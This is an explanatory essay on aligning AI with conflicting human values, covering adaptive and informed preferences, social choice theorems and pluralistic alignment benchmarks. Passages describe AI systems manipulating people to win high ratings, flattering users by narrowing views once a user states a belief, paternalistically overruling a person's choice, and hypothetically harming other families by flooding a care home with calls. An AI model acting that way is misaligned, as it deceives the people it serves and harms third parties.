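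The economist Amartya Sen argued that very deprived people often stop wanting what they have no hope of getting, so their satisfaction is a poor measure of how well they live. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Widows were generally worse off than widowers, but only about one widow in forty called her health poor or indifferent, compared with nearly half of the widowers. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in a village in Andhra Pradesh who lacked reliable clean water and didn't seem to regard this as a grievance. After a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation, they began to demand better conditions. An AI that had planned the village's spending around the women's earlier wants might never have provided clean water.

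An adjusted want isn't necessarily a mistake. If the father moves into a care home and says six months later that he likes it, he may have lowered his standards, or the home may suit him. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has argued that non-disabled people are too quick to treat disabled people's contentment as adaptation, when it may be good evidence about their lives. A reasonable test is to give people the missing option and see whether they want it. The preference of someone who has lived both with and without clean water, or both at home and in a care home, is much harder to dismiss than that of someone who has known only one.

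### Can better information repair people's wants?

People can also agree on something because one of them is wrong about the facts. Suppose the daughter and her brother both favour the month's trial at the care home. She wants their father to settle there and thinks there is a 90% chance he will. Her brother wants him home for good and thinks there is a 90% chance he will hate the place and leave. Each gains 1 unit if they get the outcome they want and loses 2 if they don't, so each expects to gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7.

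They both support the trial, but only because they disagree about the odds. She expects to gain only if the chance that he settles is above two-thirds, and her brother expects to gain only if it is below one-third. If they agreed on the chance, they couldn't both favour the trial. Harsanyi's theorem avoids this problem by requiring everyone to have the same beliefs, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, but people who answer a global survey have different beliefs.

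Philosophers have long proposed to count informed preferences instead. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", his term for repeatedly and vividly considering the relevant facts. In 1986, Peter Railton identified a person's good with what a fully informed version of that person would want for them as they actually are. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the real one to drink clear fluids.

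Railton's wording avoids an awkward result. A fully informed daughter would not want to read the care home's inspection report, because she would already know what was in it, but she would want the real daughter to read it.

The repair helps with the brother and sister, but nobody can observe a fully informed preference. Giving people the facts and asking them again is only a partial check. If an AI predicts that the daughter would choose the care home after considering everything, and she still refuses, the AI can always attribute her refusal to something she hasn't considered. Developers would lose much of what made prediction attractive, the chance to compare predictions with what people say and do.

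Vivid information can also mislead. A patient who watches a detailed film of an operation may refuse surgery that would save her life, even though the film is accurate. Somebody has to decide how vividly an informed person should picture the facts, and their decision depends partly on their own view of which choice is sensible.

Reflection may also reduce the agreement that the survey found. Suppose 90 out of 100 people want to keep a frail parent at home, 60 because they believe care homes are dangerous and 30 because they see it as a duty. If half of the 60 change their minds after learning that their local homes are safe, support falls from 90% to 60%. Other facts might have raised support, so researchers would have to run the experiment to find out how reflection changes agreement.

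Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, "coherent extrapolated volition", would have an AI act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. It relies heavily on reflection making people's wishes more alike. A commenter on *Moral Alignment*, an online post about which beings AI should serve, objected that a single lasting disagreement, such as one between a vegan and a sadist whose only joy is torturing animals, would leave such an AI unable to proceed. The commenter later withdrew the objection. It does seem too strong, since the AI could still act wherever people's wishes converged. But if reflection makes people's wishes less alike, the AI may have little to act on.

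More information may not correct adaptive preferences either. The fox could know everything about grapes and still not want them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider informed preferences only a partial solution, because people's values can change under oppression or addiction without any change in what they know.

### What about beings who can't answer?

Even if all fully informed people wanted the same thing, it could still be terrible for animals. *Moral Alignment* proposes aligning AI with the good of all sentient beings, meaning those that can feel, and credits the idea to Ronen Bar. The author had assumed that an AI aligned with human values would look after animals, because people care about them. But many people seem to care little about factory-farmed animals, shrimp or insects, and an AI could serve those people faithfully while ignoring the animals' suffering.

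One commenter replied that people who care about animals already count that concern among their values, so an AI that served everyone's values would take account of it. In this view, power determines whose values go into an AI, and developers include other people's values because they need those people's cooperation, which they don't need from animals such as hens.

That may be a realistic account of how people will negotiate over AI, but it makes the hens' interests depend entirely on human sympathy. If the share of people who care about hens fell from 30% to 3%, the AI would give the hens far less weight, even though they would be suffering just as much. Another commenter imagined a society in which only a quarter of the thinking, feeling beings were human, and thought an AI would clearly be wrong not to treat the rest as a primary concern.

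Replacing "all humans" with "all sentient beings" raises problems of its own. A commenter worried that an AI might care so much about shrimp that it eliminated humanity. Others answered that killing people is obviously not good for *all* beings. The two sides were judging "good for all beings" by different standards, so the phrase leaves much of the moral question open. If the AI adds up gains and losses, enough small benefits to shrimp could outweigh any human loss. If it must never leave anyone worse off, it can't kill people, but it also can't close a factory farm when the farmer would lose money.

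Babies, people with advanced dementia and people not yet born cannot answer a survey either. Hardly anyone thinks that a baby's pain matters only to the extent that it bothers adults. Anyone who thinks this about a hen's pain needs a reason other than the hen's inability to answer questions.

### The case against preferentism

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the name "preferentism" for four related ideas: human behaviour roughly maximises the satisfaction of preferences; rational agents maximise expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities; an AI that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences; and an AI that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences. Aiming an AI at a want that everyone shares is the easiest case of the last idea, because there is no conflict to resolve, but several of their criticisms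 still apply to it.

A preference ranks options without including the reasons for the ranking, so it gives an AI little help with new cases. Two families might both prefer to keep a parent at home, one for the company and the other because care homes are expensive. If the government made care homes free, the families would probably want different things, and an AI that had recorded only their shared preference couldn't predict which family would move the parent into one.

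Sometimes a person has no preference to record. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may be unable to rank the two, which isn't the same as finding them equally good. If they were equally good, an extra £100 on one side should settle the choice, but it may well not. If a survey requires an answer, it may record a preference that the person didn't have until the interviewer asked.

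Expected utility theory can't supply the missing premise either. It requires people's preferences to be consistent and describes how to pursue them, but it has no test for whether they are acceptable. The townspeople could therefore plan the expulsion and still meet the theory's requirements.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have an AI follow standards that suit its role. For a general assistant, these would come from the ideal of a good assistant, who doesn't presume to know what a person values, doesn't push them towards one side of a hard choice, and may refuse to harm others. They think developers already do something like this without describing it that way. Annotators typically judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they would personally enjoy it, so their choices are data about a standard.

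Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" applies here too, because a society can accept a bad standard of good assistance as easily as it can share a bad want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that the standards should come from fair agreement among the people affected. That is itself a moral premise, but they state it openly.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review published in August 2026 by Andrew Smart, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, covers 94 alignment papers from 2016 to 2024. By the team's count, 79% of the papers never defined or described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% didn't identify whose values they meant. The team argues that this commits researchers, often implicitly, to a view from economics that values are individual, fixed and reducible to a single quantity.

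These percentages are rougher than they look. The team chose from papers that cite four influential papers, all of which involve learning from human preferences, so it was likely to find many that rely on preferences. Pairs of readers gave the same answer 85.5% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, and 75.1% of the time on whether it defined values. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.47 and 0.22 for these questions, though it tends to be low when most papers get the same answer. The readers agreed just 51% of the time on whether a paper treated values as fixed or changing. The review gives an overall agreement of around 85%, but agreement across the 15 questions in its table averages about 70%.

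The 82% figure probably still describes these papers fairly, but it doesn't show that all of their authors believe values *are* preferences, just as a doctor who takes a patient's temperature isn't claiming that health is a number. The criticism is strongest for papers that optimise for preferences without discussing what those preferences are supposed to measure.

### Why not just ignore what people want?

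Defenders of preferences don't need to claim that getting what one wants is always good. Li describes a tradition in economics that treats satisfying preferences as a proxy for welfare. A more modest version is that people's wants are evidence of what is good for them, because they usually know more about their own lives than anyone else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept much of this, since they think preferences carry information about people's values.

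Suppose the daughter picks the better of two options for herself 80% of the time, an AI does so 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. She is right and the AI wrong in 24% of cases (0.8 × 0.3), and the reverse is true in 14% (0.2 × 0.7), so she is right in about 63% of their disagreements. An AI that overruled her would usually make things worse. If the AI were right 90% of the time, it would be right in about 69% of their disagreements. Overruling her would still be paternalistic, because the AI would be interfering with her choice for her own good, and being right about her life doesn't give it the authority to do that.

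This is a strong reason to respect what people want for themselves, even when others think it foolish. It does not apply to the town, because stopping 95 people from expelling five protects the five rather than saving the 95 from their own mistakes. It also gives no reason to respect a want to keep hens in tiny cages.

Adaptive preferences are harder, because outsiders can be badly wrong whether they call a want adaptive or take it at face value. Offering people more choices is usually safer than doing either. The women in Andhra Pradesh could have clean water without anyone forcing them to drink it. But a village that pays for a well may have to give up a road, so a planner sometimes has to decide how much weight to give a want that people might have if their lives were better.

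### Could common moral teaching do better?

Developers who distrust wants could look instead to the moral teaching that many civilisations share. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the writer C. S. Lewis called this the Tao, after the Chinese word for "way". He illustrated it with quotations under eight headings: kindness to people in general, special duties to one's family and country, duties to parents and ancestors, duties to children and posterity, justice, honesty, mercy, and magnanimity, which includes the courage to suffer for what is right. His sources include the Egyptian Book of the Dead, Babylonian hymns, Confucius, Cicero, the Bible and Old Norse poetry.

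Lewis accepted that an "ought" doesn't follow from an "is". He argued that even if an action will preserve society, that is no reason to do it unless society ought to be preserved. He thought that no one could prove the most basic moral principles, and that people have to start from them, as mathematicians start from axioms. So he didn't offer the list as a proof. He wrote that for those who don't see that the principles are reasonable, "even universal consent could not prove it".

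A recent proposal would put a small core of Lewis's principles into AI constitutions, the documents that some developers use to train a model's behaviour. The core would contain statements such as "promises ought to be kept" and "the helpless deserve protection", from which developers would derive more specific rules. According to the proposal, these statements are facts, and no country could dismiss them as another's ideology because so many civilisations reached them independently.

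Lewis refused to make that last claim. He doubted that civilisations had arisen independently, and said it would be absurd to treat his list as a collection of independent testimony. He was looking for examples of agreement, and took his quotations from whatever books he had to hand. The study of 60 societies by Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse is much better evidence that people share such judgments, though it can't show that the judgments are true.

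The proposal doesn't really depend on the historical claim. Hardly anyone disputes that cruelty for fun is wrong, and an AI that never gives up this principle to please a user is probably safer than one that might.

The rules are hard to derive. Lewis quotes Cicero's advice to show more kindness to those closer to us, and the biblical command to love the stranger as oneself. If a care home has one place left, and a stranger needs it slightly more than the father does, Cicero's advice favors the father and the biblical command favors the stranger. Developers could leave one of these principles out of the core, but Lewis objects to this and asks what authority people have to keep one part of the tradition and reject another that has just as good a claim.

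The proposal argues that values are easier to agree on than rules, citing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Eight states abstained from the vote in 1948. According to the proposal, each objected to a particular application and not to an underlying value, so none would have objected to a declaration of values alone. That may well be true, but one of the eight was South Africa, which abstained to protect apartheid. If its government could have signed a statement in favour of justice and carried on as before, the statement would have done little to restrain it. A defender of the proposal could answer that the government reasoned badly from a sound principle, but an AI can do the same, and a list of principles provides no way to check the conclusions an AI draws from them.

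## How can an AI serve people whose values conflict?

When a care home has one place left, an AI cannot both put someone's father first because he is family and treat a stranger as his equal. Some philosophers think conflicts like this would remain even if everyone knew all the facts and reasoned perfectly.

### Are there several basic values or only one?

The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin made the best-known case for value pluralism in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. He argued that people have many basic aims, that nobody can achieve all of them at once, and that choosing between them often means losing something important, even when the choice is right. A daughter may be right to move her father into a care home where he is safer, but the extra safety doesn't give him back his independence.

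Berlin also thought it was dangerous to believe that all good things fit together in one perfect arrangement. People who believe this can think almost any sacrifice is worth making to reach that arrangement, and he blamed the belief for a great deal of slaughter. A developer who was sure they had found the one correct scale of values might similarly feel entitled to build it into an AI over everyone else's objections.

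Monists reply that regret doesn't prove that several values are at stake. A parent who can save only one of two drowning children will grieve for the other, although both lives have the same kind of value. Monists can also admit that they are unsure what the right scale is. And they ask how anyone can choose sensibly between safety and independence without measuring them against something. John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that we need a common standard to decide between conflicting duties, and he proposed utility, roughly happiness.

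A pluralist can answer that people often compare things without a common unit. They can easily tell that never leaving the house again is worse than a small bruise without converting both into happiness. This answer is convincing for extreme cases but less helpful in close ones, where a common unit would be most useful.

Developers don't have to wait for philosophers to settle which moral theory is true. Gabriel points out that even someone who had found the true theory couldn't reliably persuade everyone else, so building it into a powerful AI would still impose it on people who reasonably disagree.

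### What if neither option is better?

Value pluralism doesn't imply that values are incomparable. The daughter might find the care home neither better than, worse than, nor equal to her father's house, as in the earlier choice between democracy and material security. Many philosophers conclude that nobody can compare such options. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Ruth Chang argued that people can compare them, but that the options stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she called "on a par".

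An awful care home would clearly be worse than the house, so the two can be compared. Its nursing could then be improved in tiny steps until it became the home the daughter is considering. Chang thinks it implausible that one tiny improvement could make comparison impossible, so the final home must be comparable with the house too.

The philosopher John Broome has suggested that such cases are merely vague. There may be no exact point at which the home becomes better than the house, just as there is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald. A monist might say instead that one option is better and the daughter can't tell which.

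If one option is better, an AI adviser might identify it with more information or a cleverer calculation. If the two are on a par, there is no better option to find. Chang thinks that a person can then give herself a reason to choose one option by committing to it, which no adviser can do for her.

### Why doesn't better prediction remove the conflict?

Suppose an AI correctly predicts that the daughter will always favour the care home, that her brother will always favour the house, and that no further information would change either of their minds. The family still has to decide, even though the AI has nothing left to predict. Better information could have helped when the siblings disagreed about the odds that their father would settle, but now they agree about the odds and disagree about how much weight to give safety.

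A good predictor can still help if it finds an option nobody had considered, such as a sheltered flat with a nurse on call, and correctly predicts that both sides would accept it. But such an option may not exist when two families want the last place in a care home.

Gabriel argues that having an AI learn good conduct from people's behaviour would not let developers avoid moral questions. They would still have to decide whose behaviour it should learn from, whether to leave out people who are plainly cruel, and how to recognise a moral expert, if there are any.

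Wu and Bodhwani similarly separate learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on those beliefs. For example, a system that combines several viewpoints has to give each a weight. Suppose it gives equal weight to "move to a care home" and "stay at home". If its developers then split the second view into "stay with a paid carer" and "stay with a relative", staying at home goes from half the total weight to two-thirds, although nobody has changed their mind. Weighting views by their number of supporters avoids this but gives small minorities very little influence. Either method might be reasonable, depending on whether the system is meant to report public opinion or to ensure people hear neglected arguments.

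### Majorities can go round in circles

Suppose a company sells an AI that watches over frail people in their own homes, and has to decide what it should put first when privacy, safety and convenience conflict. The customers fall into three equal groups:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Privacy | Safety | Convenience |
| Group 2 | Safety | Convenience | Privacy |
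| Group 3 | Convenience | Privacy | Safety |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer privacy to safety, so privacy beats safety by two to one. Groups 1 and 2 prefer safety to convenience, so safety beats convenience by the same margin. But groups 2 and 3 prefer convenience to privacy, so convenience also beats privacy. Whatever the company chooses, two-thirds of its customers would rather have something else. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this kind of cycle in 1785.

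Whoever organises the voting can decide the result, because whichever of the three options is left out of the first vote always wins. If customers first choose between privacy and safety, privacy wins and then loses to convenience. If they start with safety and convenience, privacy wins overall, and if they start with convenience and privacy, safety does.

A reward model doesn't solve the problem either. One trained on equal numbers of comparisons between each pair would give all three options the same score. It would therefore predict a 50–50 split on every pair, although the real split is always two to one.

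Cycles aren't inevitable. If people's rankings were completely random, about 9% of large groups would have a cycle among three options. Cycles can't occur if everyone places the options on the same line, such as from least to most surveillance, and prefers those nearer to their own favourite. But people who care about several values at once may not share such a line.

In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty goes well beyond majority voting. When there are at least two people and three options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one can meet all of these conditions:

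1. The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. It ranks all the options, possibly with ties, and never produces a cycle.
3. If everyone prefers A to B, it ranks A above B.
4. Its ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A and B.
5. No single person's preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else wants.

Majority voting breaks the second condition, as the company found. The Borda count, which reward models roughly follow, breaks the fourth, so adding vague answers could make gentle answers beat frank ones. If the company followed one customer's ranking, it would break the fifth.

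Despite Arrow's theorem, some decisions are better than others. If 99% of customers put safety first, the company has a very good reason to do so too. In the three-way cycle, drawing lots would be perfectly fair. The theorem also applies only to rules that use rankings. A rule that used the strength of people's preferences could avoid its result, but the company would need some way to compare one customer's distress with another's. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's view that there is probably no perfect system for combining people's interests or values, so designing such systems is partly an art.

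### Preferences about other people's lives

Sen showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that even the modest principle of preferring one option to another when everyone does can conflict with personal freedom. It seems that an AI should follow this principle, so it could face the same conflict.

In his example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. A prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let his lewd neighbour enjoy it. The neighbour would most like the prude to read it, because he thinks it would do the prude good. Failing that, he would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

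Suppose an AI has to decide who gets the book, and each man should have the final say over his own reading. Nobody reading it is then better than the prude reading it, because the prude doesn't want to, and the neighbour reading it is better than nobody reading it, because the neighbour does want to. But both men prefer the prude reading it to the neighbour reading it. Even with only two people, these rankings form a circle, so whichever outcome the AI picks will either override a man's choice about his own reading or go against something both men prefer.

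The paradox arises because each man has a preference about what the other reads. If the AI ignored those preferences, the neighbour would read the book, the prude wouldn't, and the paradox would disappear. But ignoring preferences about other people would also exclude the daughter's wish for her father to be safe, as it would in the case of the town that wanted to expel its minority. The men could instead agree that the prude will read the book and the neighbour won't, though somebody would have to check that the prude read all of it.

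Sen later suggested that people might not want all their preferences to count. The prude can dislike what his neighbour reads and still think it is none of his business. This seems sensible, but an AI would then have to predict both what people prefer and which of those preferences they think should affect a decision. The suggestion also doesn't help if the prude thinks his neighbour's reading is his business.

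### Can people agree on fair principles?

Gabriel proposes looking for principles that people with different values could all accept as fair, instead of adding up their preferences. He discusses three ways to find such principles and thinks developers could combine these methods.

One approach is to look for what the philosopher John Rawls called an "overlapping consensus", in which people agree on the same principles for different reasons. For example, some people support human rights because they think life is sacred, and others because rights have a good record of preventing harm. The main difficulty is that the most widely supported rights give the least guidance. A right not to be attacked rules out certain actions but doesn't help a ministry decide whether to spend its money on nurses or care homes. A right to health care gives the ministry a clearer goal but has less support around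 the world. Human rights also mainly concern what states owe individuals, so somebody would have to work out what they require of an AI.

AI ethics codes have a similar weakness. Gabriel describes a 2019 review of 84 codes by Anna Jobin and colleagues. They found that the codes converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed substantially over what these principles meant and how to apply them. Companies had written the largest share of the codes, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were under-represented.

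Another method is Rawls's "veil of ignorance", which asks what principles people would choose if they didn't know their position in society or their moral beliefs. Gabriel thinks they would probably insist that AI be safe, and might well want to keep some human control over it. More tentatively, he suggests they might require AI to benefit the world's worst-off people most.

Philosophers and economists disagree about what people behind the veil would choose. Suppose one care plan gives three equally common kinds of family 9, 9 and 3 units of benefit, and another gives them 6, 6 and 5. Harsanyi argued that someone who was equally likely to be in any position would choose the plan with the higher average, which is the first (7 units against about 5.7). Rawls thought they would choose the plan with the better worst position, which is the second (5 units against 3). An AI developer can't settle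 this with a survey, because nobody has been behind the veil.

Gabriel's third method is social choice, which either combines people's preferences continuously or lets them discuss and vote on an AI's basic principles. A vote can give the principles a legitimacy they would lack if a philosopher had worked them out alone. But somebody has to decide beforehand who can vote, whether countries or individuals count equally, and which voting rule to use. People may disagree about those questions for the same reasons they disagree about the principles, and a vote on the voting rule would itself need a voting rule.

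### Wiser wishes and wiser values

Under Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, the AI would act only where the wishes of improved versions of people converged. That is a reasonable precaution, but the father could fall again while the AI waits for agreement.

The main objection is that nobody could check the result. If an AI said that a wiser humanity would want every care home closed, people could either trust it or reject the procedure they had chosen. *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, a post by a researcher who had worked on InstructGPT, criticises the proposal for treating people as black boxes, with an AI watching what they do and simulating what they might want.

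The post's alternative is a moral graph, which Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman developed in their 2024 paper on human values. A language model interviews people about what matters to them in a particular situation, such as someone asking for advice about an abortion. Participants then judge whether moving from one value to another would make a person wiser in that situation. The values become points on the graph, and the judgments become arrows towards the wiser ones. Anyone can inspect the graph to see which value an AI is following and why.

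In a trial with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions, 89.1% felt the process represented them well, and about 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about an abortion, often ranked highest even though no one had labelled these people experts.

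Those figures are impressive for such divisive subjects. But people can agree on how an adviser should treat a frightened teenager and still disagree about whether abortion should be legal, so the trial is better evidence about advice than about law. Majority judgments of wisdom could also form a cycle, like the customers' votes. A commenter on the post hoped that later projects would tackle moral conflict, and warned that an AI optimizing hard for text that people would rate highly on these values would have an incentive to manipulate them. The commenter thought the good results depended partly on a language model applying the values mildly and with common sense.

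### The user's goals and everyone else's

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment from social alignment, which people often discuss as one problem. An AI has direct alignment if it pursues its operator's goals, whatever the effect on others. It has social alignment if its goals fit those of society and take account of everyone it affects. In one example, a developer named Ted wants a program that screens CVs without racial bias, so he removes race from the data. The program infers race from names and addresses and discriminates anyway, which is a failure of direct alignment. Another developer, Mark, builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network. He learns that the system greatly increases political polarisation but leaves it running. This is a failure of social alignment, since the system does what Mark wants.

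An assistant could be perfectly aligned with the daughter and still harm a needier family on the waiting list if it got her father a care home place by flooding the home with phone calls. Training the assistant to understand her better wouldn't help that family. Korinek and Balwit therefore see a large role for laws, social norms and other kinds of governance.

It leaves open how to combine the interests of everyone affected, though. Korinek and Balwit start from economists' formulas for combining everyone's welfare into one measure, but they consider the resulting ideal unattainable. In practice, they would settle for a partial ranking, in which society agrees that some outcomes are better than others and leaves the rest unranked. Such a ranking could rule out the phone calls without settling which of two equally needy families should get the place.

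Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, would leave more of these decisions to users and communities. They want AI to help people flourish, but worry that this could become paternalism if one company decides what a good life is. They therefore argue that people should be able to choose what an AI optimises for, and that many legitimate bodies should oversee it. This works well when a choice mainly affects the person making it, but communities disagree internally too. If the father's village thinks children should care for their parents at home, letting the village set the AI's goals could leave him without help to move.

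### Three kinds of pluralistic alignment

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues proposed three things a model could do when people disagree.

Under Overton pluralism, a model presents the range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that people treat as acceptable in public debate. If asked whether children should look after frail parents at home, the model would explain several positions. Somebody still has to decide which positions are reasonable, and Sorensen and his colleagues count those that significant parts of the population would agree with. In the earlier example, the town's wish to expel its religious minority could qualify by that standard. A list of positions is fine for someone exploring a question, but it is little use to a ministry that has to decide how to spend a single budget.

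With steerable pluralism, the model faithfully adopts a perspective that someone has chosen, such as Confucian ethics. Wu and Bodhwani stress that changing a model's answers is much easier than making them faithful. Suppose 60% of a group would choose a care home, and the model predicts 50% before steering and 90% afterwards. Steering has moved the prediction in the right direction but increased its error from 10 points to 30. Accuracy can also be a misleading measure of faithfulness. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models follow an organisation's own policy. In one field, it found that models were about equally accurate even though they differed greatly in how well they applied the policy. Even perfect steering doesn't settle who should choose the perspective when the answer affects several people.

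Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as people in some population do. This suits a researcher simulating a survey, but it would be a strange way to give advice. If 70% of a country favoured care homes, the model would tell seven out of ten users to choose one and the other three not to, regardless of their circumstances. A model can also be close to the right frequencies overall and still leave out a minority. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 70%, 20% and 10% of a group give three different answers. A model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0% misplaces only 10 percentage points, but it omits the third answer entirely.

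### How well do current methods work?

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested eight models for the first kind of pluralism by surveying 1,208 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each participant answered three of 60 questions on subjects such as gun control and religion, then rated from 1 to 5 how well each model's answer represented their own view. Participants also voted on each other's statements, which let the researchers group people with similar opinions. An answer counted as covering a group's view if the group gave it an average rating of at least 4.

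A model's score is the average share of views that it covers. The researchers found six views on gun control, for example, so an answer that covered two of them would score 0.33. The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. An answer that satisfied just one group on every question would score 0.169, so the models did cover more than a single view. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight models represented it would raise the score to only 0.687. Asking several chatbots the same question would therefore help, but it would still leave out nearly a third of the views.

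The models didn't simply favour the majority. When the researchers weighted each view by its number of supporters, seven of the eight models scored below 0.524, the score an answer would have received for satisfying only the largest group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings in large groups may be noisier, which would make it harder for a model to reach the threshold. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

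Neutral answers didn't necessarily cover more views. Across seven models, those that people had rated as less politically slanted tended to cover fewer, with a correlation of −0.41. Seven models are too few to be confident of the pattern, but a plausible explanation is that a bland centrist answer can avoid offending anyone while representing few people's views. *POW* (2025), which tested models on political tasks, found that most seemed unable or unwilling to express certain positions, particularly those of the authoritarian left and the liberal right.

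Models also seem to become less pluralistic when a user reveals a belief. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with the range of claims people made in real discussions, and found that the models covered fewer of those claims when a user had done so. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that training on human feedback, which pluralistic methods also build on, encourages this tendency to flatter users. A model could therefore represent a whole population well while telling each person only what they already believe. If the daughter mentioned that she was leaning towards a care home, she might hear less about the alternatives when she most needed to.

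#### What VISPA adds

Some researchers have tried to make models more pluralistic without retraining them. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) starts with a list of 31 values from several traditions, including security, justice, honour and karma. For each question, a program picks the six most relevant values. A language model writes a comment for each one, while the method adjusts the model's internal activity to push it towards that value. A main model then combines the comments, chooses one, or uses them to estimate how opinion divides.

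On health questions, VISPA's answers covered between 30.7% and 43.8% of the relevant values, depending on which of seven main models it used. On their own, those models covered between 18.9% and 38.6%. VISPA outperformed the other four methods tested on five of the models, but a method that has the model play different roles did better on the other two. These percentages aren't comparable with Poole-Dayan and colleagues' scores, because a program checked whether each value appeared in the answer, and nobody asked people who held that value whether they felt represented.

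The results on more general questions, using a model from 2023 as the main model, are mixed:

| | VISPA | Role-playing method | Team of specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values covered | 30.3% | 30.0% | 22.2% |
| Steering accuracy | 37.3% | 37.7% | 34.5% |
| Distance from human answers (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

VISPA clearly beats role-playing only at matching a population. The distance is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence used earlier. If people split 60–40, a model that predicted about 86–14 would have a distance of 0.25 (assuming base-2 logarithms), so even the best result here allows large errors. Steering accuracy was barely above a third for all three methods.

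#### What researchers haven't tested

Wu and Bodhwani's October 2026 review suggests where the evidence is thin. Of the 70 relevant works they found, only 29 specified both a kind of pluralism and a real group of people to compare the model with. Some of these covered more than one combination, so there were 38 entries. Eighteen concerned matching a population, 16 steering, and only four presenting a range of views.

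All four treated their population as a whole. Under the review's criteria, no study had tested whether models cover the range of views within particular countries or subgroups. A developer therefore has some evidence about whether models represent the views of Americans in general, but very little about whether they cover the disagreements among Pakistanis. Wu and Bodhwani's criteria were strict, so relevant work may exist outside their table.

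Even if better methods exist, companies may not use them. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that companies want consistent, easy-to-use products, and that this favours one coherent style of answer over many unless an institution explicitly commits to preserving disagreement.

### Would people accept a procedure that ruled against them?

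People who disagree about abortion might still agree on how to settle the argument. In a 2022 project supervised by the AI researcher Beth Barnes, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe tested this by surveying about 1,000 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk.

The participants were sharply divided on moral questions. For example, about 20% strongly agreed that early abortion is immoral, and about 45% strongly disagreed. Facts seemed unlikely to resolve the disagreement, since most of those who didn't consider early abortion immoral said they wouldn't change their minds even given strong scientific evidence that the fetus was conscious. On most of the moral questions, over 80% thought they were unlikely to change their view in the next ten years.

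Hobbhahn and Landgrebe then asked participants, for each of seven procedures, whether a good social policy is one that results from it. The procedures were democracy, world-class experts, maximising happiness, maximising consent, asking friends and family, thinking for a long time, and debate between well-intentioned experts. Participants considered each procedure in general, then in an imagined future where everyone was wise, well educated and well meaning. Next they imagined that the procedure had reached the opposite of their own view in this future, and finally that it had done so on abortion.

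Support rose in the imagined future and fell when the procedure went against participants' views, especially on abortion. Even then, participants on average still supported every procedure except friends and family. Democracy was the most popular. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe conclude that an AI might win wider support by following a procedure for settling disagreements than by adopting particular moral beliefs.

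They call this mild evidence, which seems fair. People tend to agree with whatever a survey proposes, which could explain much of the support in the abortion case, where the average was closest to neutral. Participants also generally expected each procedure to end up closer to their own view, and those who expected this more tended to be more supportive. The correlations were all below 0.5, so this probably explains only part of the support. Accepting an imaginary defeat is also much easier than accepting a real one, and the questions never mentioned AI.

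Someone who approves of several procedures still has to choose between them when they conflict. For example, democracy and world-class experts can reach opposite conclusions about abortion. If people ranked the procedures differently, majorities could also prefer procedure A to B, B to C, and C to A, leaving no overall winner.

Hobbhahn and Landgrebe's survey covered only one country, but it is enough to show that some people say they would accept a procedure that decided against them. It can't show how common this attitude is elsewhere, and its sample wasn't representative even of the United States. Americans grow up hearing that people should accept the result of an election they lose, while people whose governments rig elections may have good reasons not to. The seven procedures in the survey may also have suited Americans better than people elsewhere. Most participants thought religious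 bodies shouldn't help make laws, and none of the procedures involved asking religious scholars, which people in some other societies might have put first.
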